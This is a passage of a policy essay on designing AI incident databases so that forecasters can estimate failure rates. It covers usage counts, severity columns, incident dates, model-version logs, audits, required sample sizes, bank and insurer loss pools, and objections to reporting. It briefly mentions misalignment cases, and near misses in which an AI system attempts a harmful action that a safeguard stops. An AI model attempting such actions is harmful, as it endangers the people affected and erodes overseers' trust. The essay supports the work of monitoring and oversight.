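OpenAI has started to fill this gap voluntarily. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended), with reports on six cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The published reports are useful as case studies, but a forecaster cannot calculate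 a rate from six cases that the company selected.

A rise in near-miss reports can also mean that staff have become more alert. Reviewing a fixed random share of an AI system's work, as the Australian insurer did with its calls, would avoid this problem. Each review should record how far any failure got, such as whether the system only proposed a harmful action, tried it and was stopped by a safeguard, or succeeded without doing damage. If near misses start getting past more safeguards, the risk may be rising even when the number of near misses is steady.

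### Measuring use and severity

An AI incident database should collect usage data separately from incident forms. A company with no incidents in a quarter files no form, so its use would be missing from the denominator and the overall incident rate would look too high. ORX avoids this by collecting every member's income each quarter. AI developers could similarly report their total conversations or agent tasks on a fixed schedule, whether or not they had any incidents.

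The usage totals would need a breakdown by subject and by permissions. A quarterly report could separate agents that can only read files from those that can delete them or spend money. Large developers already send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months, and could include usage totals in the same filing.

Severity is harder to record because people disagree about how to weigh a death against a privacy breach. A database can avoid having to weigh them by recording deaths, injuries, people affected and money lost in separate columns. A scale from "minor" to "critical" is easier to fill in, but it doesn't show how much worse one level is than the next, so forecasters can't use it to estimate the tail of the severity distribution.

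Rough numbers would be enough for that. Suppose a database records only whether an incident affected at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and 100 incidents reach the lowest level while 20 reach the next. If the sizes follow a Pareto curve, the number of incidents falls by a factor of five for every tenfold increase in size, so α is log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7. The same curve implies four incidents affecting at least 1,000 people and 0.8 affecting at least 10,000. An α below 1 also means that the average is not stable. A company can often estimate the number of people affected to the nearest power of ten within days, while an exact figure might take months.

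### Dates and versions

The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident occurred, when the provider detected it and when the provider realised it was reportable. It also distinguishes first, follow-up and final reports. Sidhu and colleagues object that the Commission has not defined its terms precisely, so an "end date" could mean when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. They suggest marking each date as known, estimated or unknown.

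Separate dates let an analyst correct for incidents that nobody has found yet. If companies have usually discovered 40% of incidents in the quarter when they happened, and have discovered 20 from the latest quarter so far, the real number is probably about 50. Without the correction, the latest quarter would look safer than earlier ones. California's single date makes this calculation impossible. The dates also show whether a company reported on time. OpenAI filed a report on the German wiki with the Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when.

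The version field needs more than a product name, because a developer can change a model's safeguards or tools without renaming it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a time-stamped log of model updates and changes to safety filters and tool access. If the incident record included the version and the time, an analyst could use the log to look up which safeguards and tools were in place. Customers would need similar logs, since they decide what the system may do in their own business.

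### Checking and sharing the records

Regulators do not yet seem to have a reliable count of incidents even at the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. Complete incident reports would already have given the Commission this information.

Arnold and Llerena think outside auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Auditors would be most useful to forecasters if they also checked companies' incident records against the logs.

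Auditors should concentrate on conversations that the company's monitors flagged or users complained about, and take a smaller random sample of the rest to find problems that the monitors miss. A random sample alone would not be enough because, by the rule of three, 300 conversations without a failure would still allow up to about a million failures in a service with 100 million conversations.

Confidentiality is also harder to maintain for AI than for banks. ORX has dozens of members, so it can protect them by removing their names. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a date and a short description will often identify the developer. A data pool for businesses that use AI systems would have far more members and could protect them better. It would also hold more information about harm, because those businesses deal with the people affected.

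Banks have a reason to send ORX good data because they get other banks' data in return. AI companies get no such data back when they report to a regulator. A similar pool could give them event-level records of other companies' failures, which would help them test their own systems. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should share reports with those able to act on them, including federal agencies and allied countries, because most of the work is done once a report exists. The same reasoning supports sharing anonymised records with contributors.

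### How many events are enough

The relative standard error of a rate estimated from n independent events is about 1/√n, or 10% with 100 events, 20% with 25 and 50% with 4. Four serious incidents are therefore enough to estimate the risk roughly, but not to tell whether it has fallen by a third.

Testing an indicator takes more data than estimating a rate. Suppose a pool divides AI systems into two groups with equal use, one with high values of some indicator and one with low values, and records 72 incidents. If the indicator is useless, each group should have about 36. A split as uneven as 45 to 27, in either direction, would happen by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. If systems with high values have twice the risk, the expected split is 48 to 24, and the high group will have at least 45 incidents, enough to detect the difference, about 80% of the time.

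| How much a high value multiplies the risk | Incidents needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 72 |
| 1.5 | About 200 |
| 1.25 | About 640 |

These figures assume that the indicator is high for half of all use. If it is high for only a tenth, as with a warning that appears in one year out of ten, detecting a doubling takes about 140 incidents.

How long this takes depends on the number of firms in the pool. If each firm expects one serious incident in ten years, a pool of 200 firms would collect 72 in under four years, and a pool of 20 would need 36 years. If near misses were ten times as common, the smaller pool could collect 72 of them in under four years, but the result would show only that the indicator predicts near misses. Incidents caused by the same flaw are not independent, so 72 incidents from a dozen flaws would be far too few.

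### Attempts to pool AI losses

*Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) describes how Oxford Economics, a consultancy, and HCLTech, a technology company, searched listed companies' SEC filings for AI losses, concentrating on the American financial sector. The two firms found no explicit reference to an AI incident, although mentions of AI risk were increasing (HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*).

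Company disclosures are an incomplete record of AI incidents because listed companies only have to disclose what matters to investors, and a $5 million loss from a faulty AI system is small for a large bank. A company might also describe such a loss as a processing error without mentioning AI. Oxford Economics and HCLTech proposed a common classification with five types of incident: operational failures, errors in decision support, trading anomalies, fraud and misuse, and failures of compliance and privacy. When Alfi and Cone wrote in March 2026, nobody had tested it with people in the industry.

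Bank loss pools probably already contain AI losses, filed under ordinary event types. Marking each event in which AI played a part would be enough to separate them, and the records would include amounts, dates and a measure of each bank's size. If a pool received 50,000 events a year and one in 500 involved AI, there would be 100 marked events after one year, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10%.

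The marking would need a clear rule, though, because banks might disagree about whether to mark a fraud that an AI detector failed to catch. All banks would also have to start marking on the same date. Otherwise, the number of AI losses would appear to climb as more banks adopted the practice. A bank's gross income measures its size but not its use of AI, so the pool could estimate AI losses per euro of income but not per decision that an AI system made.

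Insurers are another possible source. A claim file normally contains the amount and the dates of the loss and the claim. Insurers also know how many policies they have sold, so they can calculate a rate. But claims show only the losses that a policy covers, and insurers treat them as confidential. Published pools of AI claims are hard to find. If an insurer starts to exclude AI failures from ordinary policies, it will also see fewer claims for them, regardless of how many failures happen.

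### Objections to reporting

**Legal liability.** Companies worry that a report will become evidence against them in a lawsuit. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant who obtains the report could still use the facts in it. Keeping reports confidential reduces this risk but makes them less useful to outside researchers. ORX lets banks withhold the amount of a legal loss until the case is settled. This compromise would transfer fairly well to AI, since the database would still record the event on time.

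Badly designed reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies will be tempted to skip risk assessments if they only have to report when they have done one. They propose setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies anonymise and combine some of their reports. At present, a company that voluntarily discloses failures attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't.

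NHTSA declined to collect near misses from car companies because of the extra work, and AI services could have many more near misses than cars do. Sampling would avoid most of that work. A company could report every severe incident and a random one in 100 of the minor ones. If the sample contained 50 records, the estimated total would be about 5,000 minor incidents, with a standard error of 14%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a brief notice while they are still dealing with an incident and the details later.

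Rules that spare companies from reporting the same incident twice can split the data between regulators. European financial firms report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they would need to file an additional report under the AI Act only when an incident involves fundamental rights. A payment outage caused by a bank's faulty AI system could therefore appear only in the financial regulator's records. If both sets of records labeled AI incidents the same way, regulators could combine them without asking banks for a second report.

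**Trade secrets.** Usage figures could reveal how well a product is selling, and a detailed account of a failure could help attackers. Under SB 53, officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before they share a report. But forecasters do not need exact usage figures. A rate estimated from 25 incidents already has an error of about 20%, so rounding usage to the nearest 10% would add almost no error. A pool could also release figures a few months late, when competitors would gain less from them.

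The most serious objection for a forecaster is that AI systems change too fast. A developer may replace a model before it has caused enough serious incidents to estimate a rate, so the database would always describe systems that are no longer in use. If five successive versions each cause four incidents over equal amounts of use, the estimated rate for any one version has an error of 50%. Combining them gives 20 incidents and an error of 22%, but the combined rate is useful only if the versions are about equally risky.

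An analyst cannot easily check whether the rate of rare failures changed from one model version to the next. If the true rate halved, four incidents might be followed by two, but counts that small often differ by that much by chance. Common failures and near misses are numerous enough that a change between versions can show up within weeks. For rare failures, it may be more useful to compare permissions, which can stay the same across several models. If a database recorded permissions with each incident and each measure of use, forecasters could test whether agents that can make payments without approval have larger losses from one model to the next.
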